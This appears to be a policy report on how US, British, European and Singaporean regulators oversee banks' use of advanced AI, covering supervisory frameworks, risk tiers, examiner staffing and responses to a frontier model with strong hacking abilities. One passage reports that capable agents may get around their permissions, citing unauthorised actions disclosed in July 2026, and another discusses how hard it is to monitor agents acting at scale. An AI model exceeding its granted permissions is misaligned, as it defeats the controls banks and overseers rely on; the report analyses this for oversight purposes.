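*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the framework's components in more detail. Under the section on model risk, a bank may adapt how much and how often it tests language models, and how independent the testers are, because these systems can give different answers to the same request and suppliers keep updating them. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. It also addresses outside agents,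 such as a customer's AI assistant, that deal with the bank through its usual channels.

The framework distinguishes two forms of human control. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it, with both the authority and the practical ability to step in. That practical ability is hard to ensure. A loan officer can approve a hundred recommendations a day, though perhaps not carefully, but a person would need software that picks out suspicious payments to meaningfully monitor an agent making thousands of them an hour.

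### Risk tiers based on consequences

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a use of AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

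The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors could include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how it affects customers and the bank's finances, how sensitive the data are, what the system has permission to do, and which other systems depend on it. An agent that only summarises loan files would rank fairly low. If it could also recommend refusals, it would rank higher, and if it could release money without approval, higher still. The bank may repeat the assessment whenever the use changes materially, so it should reassess if a vendor adds a permission.

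This approach suits supervisors with few AI specialists, because an ordinary examiner can find out what an agent is allowed to do without knowing how its model works. It also fits the limits of testing, since test results can justify using an agent that only reads files far more easily than one that moves money unattended.

The classification is weak because it depends on the permissions holding. A simple program stays within its permissions largely because it can do nothing else, but a highly capable agent might find a way around them. The unauthorised actions disclosed in July 2026 show that such limits can fail. The OCC's rule takes some account of this by including cybersecurity and permitted use among its components. But a bank that classified its agents only by what they are supposed to do could put a very capable one in too low a tier.

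### Guidance without new obligations

The OCC says repeatedly that the framework places no new requirements on banks. It does not set enforceable standards, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. Examiners should treat AI as something that can add to existing risks, such as credit or compliance risk, rather than as a separate category. According to Newsroom America's summary of the OCC's releases, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly as the technology changes.

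Banks will probably read the new framework closely. Schroeder points out that banks typically follow such guidance although it is not binding, and a bank that knows the likely questions has a reason to prepare answers. SR 11-7 gained much of its influence this way. But SR 11-7 set out what banks should do, whereas the new framework mostly describes what they "may" or "could" do. An examiner can ask whether anyone independent has tested the lending agent, but a bank that answers no has not fallen short of any expectation in the framework.

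Neither the Federal Reserve nor the FDIC appears to have published an equivalent framework. In July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for a lighter touch where banks use AI in low-risk ways, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). Even without written guidance, US regulators have been asking banks how they use advanced models, what limits they place on them and how they monitor them.

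The Treasury has also produced voluntary material. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes the first two of six planned resources, which the department issued in February: a lexicon of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial services.

### The state examiners' guide

State regulators acted before the OCC. On 16 September, their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework offers examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers.

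State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, and most of these banks are small. Many therefore fall below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, so the state guide reaches the banks that the federal guidance addresses least. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the state guide also covers generative AI. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling firms how they were expected to document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

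Small banks usually buy their AI from vendors, so a list of questions may be more useful to them than a long account of validation theory. If an examiner asks who tests a lending agent after an update, the bank has to ask its vendor. If many banks ask the same question, the vendor might provide an answer that no small bank could get alone.

### Britain and Singapore

The existing guidance from Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, can cover generative AI. SS1/23 defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into an output, which may be qualitative, so a language model that writes credit summaries can fit the definition. When the regulator sorts models by complexity, it also considers how easily people can interpret and explain them. But many smaller lenders fall outside SS1/23 because they do not use internal models to calculate their capital requirements.

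The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing duties, especially the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It also relies on rules that make named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm. The FCA has set up a programme in which firms can test AI in live markets with its support. In January 2026 a committee of MPs found this approach too vague and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how the duties apply to AI and how much senior managers must understand about the systems they are accountable for.

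Singapore has gone further towards guidance written for AI. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, its central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate every use by its impact, complexity and how far the institution relies on it. It would then apply controls when developing or buying a system, testing it, monitoring it and making later changes. Institutions would have twelve months to adapt once the guidelines became final.

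Singapore's rating includes complexity, whereas the OCC's approach puts most weight on consequences. Singapore's guidelines are not law, and breaking one is not an offence, but how well an institution follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of its risk. The US agencies chose not to give their guidance this role in SR 26-2.

### The dispute over leaving AI out

Defenders of the US approach argue that detailed guidance would soon be wrong. Chris Stanley accepts much of this argument in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026). He writes that regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI move too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks still have to deal with the risks. The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose supervisor's model became outdated while fixed in a formal rule, supports the worry about speed.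 A rule from early 2025 on testing chatbots would have offered little guidance on agents that carry out tasks.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, despite the lack of rules. His argument has some merit, because an examiner does not need a rule about language models to ask who checked a system, what they found and whether anyone fixed the problems. Flexible guidance also spares a small bank from commissioning an elaborate validation of a tool that only drafts its newsletters.

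Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts an appeal by state attorneys general with a year in which federal banking agencies kept agentic AI outside their guidance. The attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction. Their concern is understandable because banks are quickly adopting the excluded systems, which can act without waiting for a person. Banks now have more detailed federal guidance on validating a traditional credit score than on validating an AI agent that might override it.

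The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual, rather than a committee, accountable for the continuing performance of each AI agent in its critical processes. SR 26-2 does not require banks to name such a person for agents. The OCC's framework mentions doing so, but only as something a bank may arrange. Britain's rules on senior managers come closer to requiring it, although one executive responsible for all of a bank's models may know little about any particular agent.

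The speed at which AI changes is a good reason not to write detailed technical tests, but a much weaker reason not to write general principles. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years because it did not specify which statistical test to use, and its principle of effective challenge applies however a model works. Singapore's proposal applies general principles to AI agents, and the OCC described sixteen components within seven months of calling the technology too novel for the guidance.

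The exclusion also gives validators less influence inside a bank. A validator who wants to delay a popular product has always been able to say that the supervisor expects a proper review. That argument is now weaker for the lending agent, and the validator has to persuade colleagues who may have promised savings from it. A careful bank will test the agent anyway. Outside pressure is most needed at a bank where validators would fail to persuade their colleagues, but an examiner there may have to wait to act until the agent's mistakes amount to an unsafe practice.

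## How much AI expertise do sector regulators have today?

The OCC's new questions about AI help only if the examiner who asks them can tell a good answer from a bad one. There is no public count of examiners who can. Most of the evidence comes from agency-wide staffing figures, a few audits, and surveys in which regulators rate themselves.

### How financial authorities rate themselves

In a survey of 148 financial supervisors, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% said they could not adequately assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. The results appear in the State of SupTech Report 2025 (SupTech, or supervisory technology, is software that supervisors use in their own work), which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and a company called Digital Transformation Solutions published in December 2025. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues discuss the results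 in an article for S&P Global and expect this lack of capacity to weaken supervision over time. Some of them have an interest in regulators buying more technology, because they work with Digital Transformation Solutions, which runs a technology platform for governments.

The other large survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers 130 central banks and other financial authorities. About 20% described their own use of AI as advanced, compared with 40% of the financial firms surveyed. The share was 33% among authorities in rich countries and 10% elsewhere. These figures measure authorities' own use of AI rather than their ability to supervise a bank's use of it. An authority could use a chatbot to summarise its correspondence without having any staff who can assess a bank's AI lending agent.

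The survey's questions about data are more revealing. Up to 120 authorities said what they collect about AI in the firms they oversee:

| Subject | Collect data now | No plan to within two years |
|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risks | 13% | 44% |
| Discrimination and bias | 5% | 59% |
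| AI systems that make markets move together | 5% | 57% |

Four out of five financial authorities do not collect data on AI suppliers, so they may not know which banks to warn if the model behind their lending agents is faulty. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, also found them at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

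Self-ratings are weak evidence of skill. An official who knows little about AI may not realise how much the authority is missing, while a team of specialists may rate itself harshly because it understands the problem. Answers about whether an authority collects data are more reliable because they require less judgement. The results of both surveys also depend on who replied. In the Cambridge Centre's survey, participation was voluntary, 61% of the authorities were in emerging and developing economies, and only two were in North America. The results therefore provide very little evidence about the agencies that supervise the largest US banks.

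### Fewer people at the US bank agencies

Staffing figures for those agencies are better, and they have fallen sharply:

| Agency | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 3,610 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 | 2,767 estimated for fiscal 2026 | −23% |
| FDIC | Over 6,300 employees before the 2025 cuts | Just over 5,000 in January 2026 | −20% |
| Federal Reserve's supervision division in Washington | Nearly 500 authorised posts | About 350 planned for the end of 2026 | −30% |
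| Office of Financial Research | 196 employees before the 2025 cuts | 70 planned for 2026 | −64% |

The OCC originally planned a deeper cut, to 2,571. In June 2026 it offered staff another round of buyouts after reviewing its operations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026). In its latest budget, the OCC expects little further change in 2027.

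The totals cover all staff, so they do not show how many AI or modelling specialists left. The losses were uneven. *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, cites sources who said some OCC teams were losing well over two-thirds of their staff. The OCC's economists, its main source of modelling expertise since the 1990s, were among those facing heavy cuts.

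At the FDIC, the losses came mostly from resignation offers, early retirement and ordinary departures. People who can retire or easily find another job are most likely to accept such offers, and they are often the most experienced. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) reports that another 17% of the remaining staff could retire in 2026. A new examiner takes three years to train, so one hired at the end of 2026 would be fully trained at the end of 2029. By then, banks will have replaced the models behind their AI agents several times.

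The Federal Reserve's cut applies to the division in Washington that directs supervision, while most of the Fed's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reports that the division would shrink mainly through departures and voluntary incentives. Michael Barr, who led the review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, said the cuts would impair supervisors' ability to act quickly and forcefully, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

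The Treasury's Office of Financial Research is small but relevant because it watches for risks that build up across many firms. It lost about half its staff in 2025, and the Treasury plans to cut it further, according to CFO Brew's *Treasury plans to shrink office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026).

Supporters of the cuts can point out that the agencies also have less work. The number of banks has been falling, and the FDIC has decided to examine many smaller banks less often for compliance with consumer law. In September 2026 the head of the OCC said he was also limiting the number of days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). These changes make the workload fit the staff, but they also leave less time for unfamiliar subjects such as AI, which take examiners longer than familiar ones.

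### What auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the OCC, a US bank regulator, issued 17 formal notices, or about three a year, between fiscal 2020 and early 2025 telling banks to correct something about their use of AI. The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023. It issued no formal notices in that review and found many of the banks' practices satisfactory, but some banks had rated their AI models as low risk, which meant less frequent checks. The banks also provided little information on how they tested for bias.

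The small number of notices could mean that banks managed AI well or that examiners missed problems. The review of seven banks somewhat supports the first explanation. But most of that AI was older machine learning, which banks' validators already understood fairly well, so the record offers little evidence about language models and agents.

Other regulators found problems quickly. In 2023 the SEC examined about 30 investment advisers and found that most had no comprehensive policies on AI and several had misrepresented how they used it. The National Credit Union Administration criticised a credit union for a program that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income. None of these findings required understanding how a model works, which suggests that ordinary examiners can catch many problems if they have time to ask questions.

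A lack of legal powers also limits what staff at the credit union regulator can do. Credit unions typically buy their AI because they cannot afford to build it, but the regulator has no authority to examine their technology vendors. In 2015 the GAO asked Congress to consider granting that authority, and it repeated the recommendation in 2025. The regulator's own 2016 guidance on models covered only those for interest-rate risk, so its examiners had to draw on the bank agencies' guidance for all other models. The bank agencies have since withdrawn that guidance and left generative AI out of its replacement.

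All these regulators were training staff on AI. It is hard to know how much this helped because, according to FedScoop, an earlier GAO report found that the agencies had not regularly collected data on their staff's financial technology skills or fully worked out which skills they needed. An agency without such data also cannot tell whether a buyout has removed the staff who understand machine learning.

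### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has handled far more AI products than any bank supervisor. By July 2025 its public list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had about 1,250 entries, most of them for radiology, and was growing by more than 200 a year. A company must usually get the FDA's permission before selling a medical device that carries significant risk, so the agency's reviewers regularly see test results for AI products, whereas a bank examiner may see an AI agent only when a bank uses one.

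That expertise proved easy to disrupt. In February 2025 the government dismissed hundreds of probationary FDA employees, including reviewers of AI devices. Within about ten days the agency asked many of the device reviewers to return. Fees from device makers paid for many of these jobs, so dismissing the reviewers saved taxpayers little. In April the health department began cutting about 3,500 more FDA jobs. It said the cuts would not affect reviewers, but reviewers depend on the support staff who were leaving.

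The FDA has found a way to reduce the work that each update creates. Normally, a company that significantly changes a device needs a new review. Under a law from December 2022, it can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each change must meet;
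- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will control those risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a set of scans that weren't used to train it. If the new version passes this test, the company can release it without another review. The FDA has to judge the test only once, and the company runs it each time it retrains the software.

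A bank supervisor could borrow this idea for the lending agent. The bank would agree in advance which tests a new version must pass and what happens if it fails. The examiner would then judge the tests instead of every version, which would make good use of a few specialists. But a plan works best when the company controls the change and can describe it beforehand. When a frontier developer replaces its model, neither the bank nor its vendor knows everything that has changed, and a fixed set of tests may miss a new fault or ability. The bank would need broader tests than a device maker that retrains its own software, and the right to keep using the old version while it runs them.

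### Automated driving: investigating after the fact

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates defects and can order recalls. It therefore needs engineers who can use crash reports and company data to work out why an automated system failed.

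The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has very few AI experts. It set up an office for automated vehicle safety in 2023. In February 2025 the government dismissed roughly 30 of the agency's 800 or so employees, and the Financial Times reported that the cuts fell disproportionately on that office. Including later voluntary departures, the agency lost about a quarter of its staff that year.

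NHTSA's caseload was growing at the same time. In October 2025 the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles after 58 reports that the company's driver-assistance software had violated traffic laws, such as by running red lights. The same month, it began investigating whether Waymo's driverless taxis failed to stop for school buses. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December to update their software.

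The number of vehicles overstates the engineers' workload, because one investigation can cover all the vehicles that share the same software. Each investigation also matters more, because a single fault can be in millions of cars. A manufacturer can release new software while the engineers are still studying the old version.

### Britain's attempt to spread skills

Because Britain relies on existing regulators to oversee AI, their skills matter more than they would under a single AI authority. A 2022 study by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found large differences in how ready regulators were for AI and proposed a shared hub of expertise. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build regulators' AI capabilities. It also asked the main regulators to publish their plans, including how their current capability compared with what they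 thought they needed.

£10 million divided among a dozen regulators is a little over £800,000 each, enough to employ perhaps eight specialists for a year. A House of Commons committee called the sum clearly insufficient that May.

The regulators' plans were also self-assessments, and their starting points differed widely. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said in 2025 that it had about 60 AI experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with discrimination by AI in any industry, had a total budget of about £17 million that had not risen for years. When ministers asked regulators for new plans in January 2026, the weakest still had no obvious way to catch up, because a small regulator cannot hire a dozen AI specialists and would not have enough work for all of them.

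### Pay at regulators and AI laboratories

Bank supervisors have long competed with banks for modellers, and AI laboratories pay much more. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times as much, before any salary. The stock may lose value, and awards differ widely between researchers and other staff, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

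The bank agencies can pay more than the ordinary government scale, and so can the FDA for certain scientists under a 2016 law, but none can come close to what a leading AI laboratory pays. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that this pay gap makes it hard for regulators to recruit specialists, and warns that a regulator without its own experts comes to depend on what companies choose to tell it.

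The pay gap with companies like OpenAI matters most for a body that has to examine frontier developers. People who could supervise a bank's use of AI are more likely to be considering an offer from a bank, a consultancy or a software company. Those employers also pay more than the state, but interesting work, job security and shorter hours can sometimes make up the difference. Job security has become a weaker attraction in the United States, where nearly 378,000 people left 22 major federal agencies in 2025, according to the GAO.

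### Borrowing experts

A regulator that cannot hire an expert may be able to bring one in on secondment, which means the expert works there for a limited time while keeping their job at another organisation. The World Economic Forum and the Cambridge SupTech Lab run a programme that lends private-sector experts to financial supervisors for short, remote projects. *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (Wellington and Resch, 2025) describes two of these projects.

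A team from Abhi, a Pakistani financial technology company, designed an AI system for a central bank in the Middle East. The system reads consumer complaints in Arabic or English, including handwritten ones, and turns each into a structured record in seconds. The software company Regnology studied how Mongolia's financial regulator works, found that staff did much of the work by hand in Excel, and drew up a plan for new technology.

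Both regulators got something useful at little apparent cost, but the results are modest. When Wellington and Resch wrote, the complaints system was a proof of concept and the Mongolian regulator was still preparing its first project. Neither secondment was meant to teach supervisors how to examine a bank's AI. The Mongolian project also shows the risk of borrowing experts from industry. Regnology sells regulatory reporting technology, and its plan gave priority to automated data reporting. That may well be what the regulator needed most, but judging that would take some expertise.

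The study of US bank regulators' careers was fairly reassuring about people who move between regulation and industry, but von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of industry in their last year in office. A secondee who will return to a bank in six months has the clearest conflict of interest, so a regulator could have the secondee train examiners but take no part in decisions about the bank or its rivals.

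Expert panels are cheaper and quicker to set up, but a regulator can ignore them and industry can dominate them. Von Knebel cites the EU's expert group on AI ethics, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members. A regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision, lets officials see new technology early. But it can cost six figures to run, and the regulator may lose what its officials learned when they leave.

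A pool of experts shared among regulators avoids some of these conflicts because its members work for the public permanently. It would suit small regulators best, since each might need a specialist for only a few weeks a year. Four British regulators, including Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, tried a limited version by running a joint AI advice service for about a year from April 2024. It answered questions from companies whose products fell under more than one of the four, so they didn't have to ask each regulator separately, but it did not supply experts to inspect AI systems. A pool that supplied inspectors would have to decide which regulator gets them first when several have emergencies at once.

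### AI as a supervisor's tool

Supervisors can also use AI to get more out of the staff they have. GAO describes a Federal Reserve tool that searches the documents from bank examinations, which examiners used to go through by hand. Each bank usually has between 100 and more than 1,000 of these documents. Fernández and colleagues give examples with measured time savings. A central bank they interviewed built an agent that identifies the riskiest areas of a supervised firm and suggests next steps, which cut review time from a week to less than a day. Italy's securities regulator cut the time needed to check a green bond's disclosures for misleading claims from four hours to ten minutes.

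These figures measure speed, and Fernández and colleagues do not give the tools' error rates. A ten-minute review is no improvement if it misses an important false claim. The central bank did say that its agent can find problems that people miss. A supervisor could check this by having people redo a random sample of the reviews.

Estimates of how many supervisors use such tools depend on what each survey counts as use. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* reports that the share using AI for supervision rose from 24% in its 2025 survey to about 74% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a small sample of 35 institutions and counts any use at all, such as summarising a document. In the State of SupTech survey, only 2% had generative AI in sustained use, and 36% said it was not yet applicable to their work. In the Cambridge Centre's survey, 24% of authorities were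 using or testing AI in their inspections, but only 5% had fully deployed it.

Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues studied 112 financial authorities and found that those with institution-wide strategies for technology and data used about 20 more supervisory applications on average. Better-funded authorities may be more likely to have both a strategy and more applications, so a strategy document alone might achieve much less than this difference suggests. The World Bank also found that the developing-country authorities with the most advanced uses of generative AI had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years.

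Using AI also makes a supervisor's checks less independent. In the Cambridge Centre's survey, 48% of authorities and 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models. A supervisor's tool may therefore make the same mistakes as the bank's agent it is checking. Switching to a rival model would only partly help, so a person still has to read some of the files.

AI could plausibly make up for some of the lost staff. Suppose examiners spend two-fifths of their time reading documents, and a tool halves that. This would free a fifth of their time, about the share of staff the FDIC lost in 2025. The examiners who stayed could use that time to ask more banks about their AI, but they might still need someone with more technical knowledge to judge the answers.

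## How quickly do regulators respond when AI capabilities jump?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. The same day, US officials warned the heads of several large banks about it in person. The European Central Bank took thirteen weeks to ask the banks it supervises for written plans, due by the end of October. The announcement is a good test of how fast sector regulators can move, and which parts of their job they do quickly, because so many authorities reacted to it.

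### What Mythos could do and why banks were exposed

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). In the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, named three advances over earlier tools. Mythos could search for flaws by itself, at much greater speed and scale. It could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which used to take a team of experts days. It could also study a software patch and work out how to attack systems that still lacked it in hours rather than weeks, so every patch put at risk the banks that had not yet installed it.

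Banks have good reason to install patches slowly. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, explains in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) that banks rank repairs by risk and test them first, because a faulty patch can cause an outage. If too many critical flaws come to light at once, a bank has to either leave some open or cut back on testing.

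Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, point out that banks are closely connected and rely on long chains of commercial software, open-source code and outside suppliers. An attacker needs only one way in, so a bank must protect every system all the time. They estimate that the computing for a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, though these are presumably less likely to succeed.

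Defenders can use the same abilities. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Firefox's developers fixed about six times as many security bugs a month after the announcement. By mid-May, large US banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged in their systems, according to a Reuters report cited by Insurance Journal (2026).

### What the authorities did

| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | Event |
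|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | US Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair warn bank chiefs |
| April 10 | 3 | Bank of Canada meets the country's major banks |
| April 13 | 6 | UK AI Security Institute publishes its tests of the model |
| April 17 | 10 | US agencies issue new model guidance that leaves out generative AI |
| May 13 | 36 | ECB urges banks to update their resilience plans |
| May 15 | 38 | Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury issue a joint statement |
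| May 18 | 41 | Press reports that Anthropic will brief the Financial Stability Board |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic puts a model of the same class on general release |
| July 7 | 91 | ECB asks banks for action plans; ESRB publishes its warning |
| September | 147 to 176 | New York regulator tells firms that new models can affect their risk assessments |
| October 13 | 189 | Reuters reports closer scrutiny in the United States and Europe |
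| October 31 | 207 | Euro area banks' action plans fall due |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell could brief the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs on the first day partly because many bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes the briefing as private. Smaller banks probably learned of it from the press a few days later, although they run much of the same software.

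The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of a standing group where it discusses resilience with the industry, Insurance Journal reported in April. The joint statement followed on May 15, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The three authorities told boards to understand the risk, and told firms to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, check their suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks. In a note under the statement, which the FCA published, they said it was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

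By mid-May, the ECB, Australia's securities regulator and the financial authorities of Japan, Singapore and South Korea had issued public statements or called in bank chiefs, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, asked Anthropic to brief the board's member finance ministries and central banks. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported on May 18 that the company was set to do so.

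In a letter of July 7, the ECB went further than these warnings and told the chief executives of the largest euro area banks to submit a plan with specific measures, resources, named responsibilities and deadlines (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The plan had to cover faster patching, better detection of attacks and checks on suppliers, as well as slower work such as replacing outdated systems. On the same day, the ESRB said in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) that it had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

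A New York state regulator issued a gentler reminder in September. Its notice gave the launch of powerful new AI models as an example of a change that can require banks and insurers to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

By October, supervisors were also worried about agents that banks run themselves. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

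### Who could test the model

The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview. It had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with earlier ones, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

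One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in some attempts. In a separate set of expert-level tasks, it succeeded 68.6% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, scored 71.4%. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

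With these results, British authorities did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of what its model could do. They also learned within weeks that a rival had caught up, so the danger to banks no longer depended on whether Anthropic kept its model private. Outside analysis can also correct a developer's account. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

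No bank supervisor appears to have published its own test of the model, and the bank regulators gave the public no evidence beyond what Anthropic had published. Some US agency may have examined the model in private. Anthropic had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before the announcement, and the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in an interview quoted by Bloomberg that the company had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

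The ECB was in a weaker position. About 40 to 50 organisations had access to Mythos, none of them euro area banks, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. Elderson told the banks that lack of access was no excuse for inaction and advised them to look for flaws with existing AI tools. He also suggested watching what other banks were prioritising, especially those with access. This was sensible given how little information they had, but a bank that copies another's repairs may miss flaws in software that only it uses.

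A British national institute could test Mythos, but most British banks could not run it on their own systems. The Bank of England's Bailey said on May 29 that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Rodríguez Fernández writes that the company had agreed, at the White House's request, not to distribute it more widely. In mid-July only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the local operations of US lenders, a government adviser said in a report carried by Euronext. By then Anthropic had begun to offer a successor, Mythos 5, to organisations outside the United States.

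Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the general release of Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards make the model less useful to criminals, but they can also hinder a bank that wants to attack its own systems to find vulnerabilities. Banks therefore had nine weeks before the technology spread, and many still lacked the full model to use for defence when that time ended.

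The ESRB wants the EU and its member states to get timely access to new frontier models. It warned that limiting access to certain kinds of institutions or certain countries would help fragment the EU's single market in finance.

### Guidance, examinations and model releases

US banking agencies issued general guidance on models in 2000, 2011 and 2026. They usually conduct a full examination of each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks. Between April and December 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and then GPT-6.2, and Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.2. A bank examined in April could therefore face attackers using models several versions newer by its next examination.

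New version numbers do not say how much more the models can do. The UK institute measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). At the two rates, this gives:

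| Interval | Months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos announcement to general release of a similar model | 2.1 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Mythos announcement to deadline for euro area banks' plans | 6.8 | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| Between full examinations of most US banks | 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
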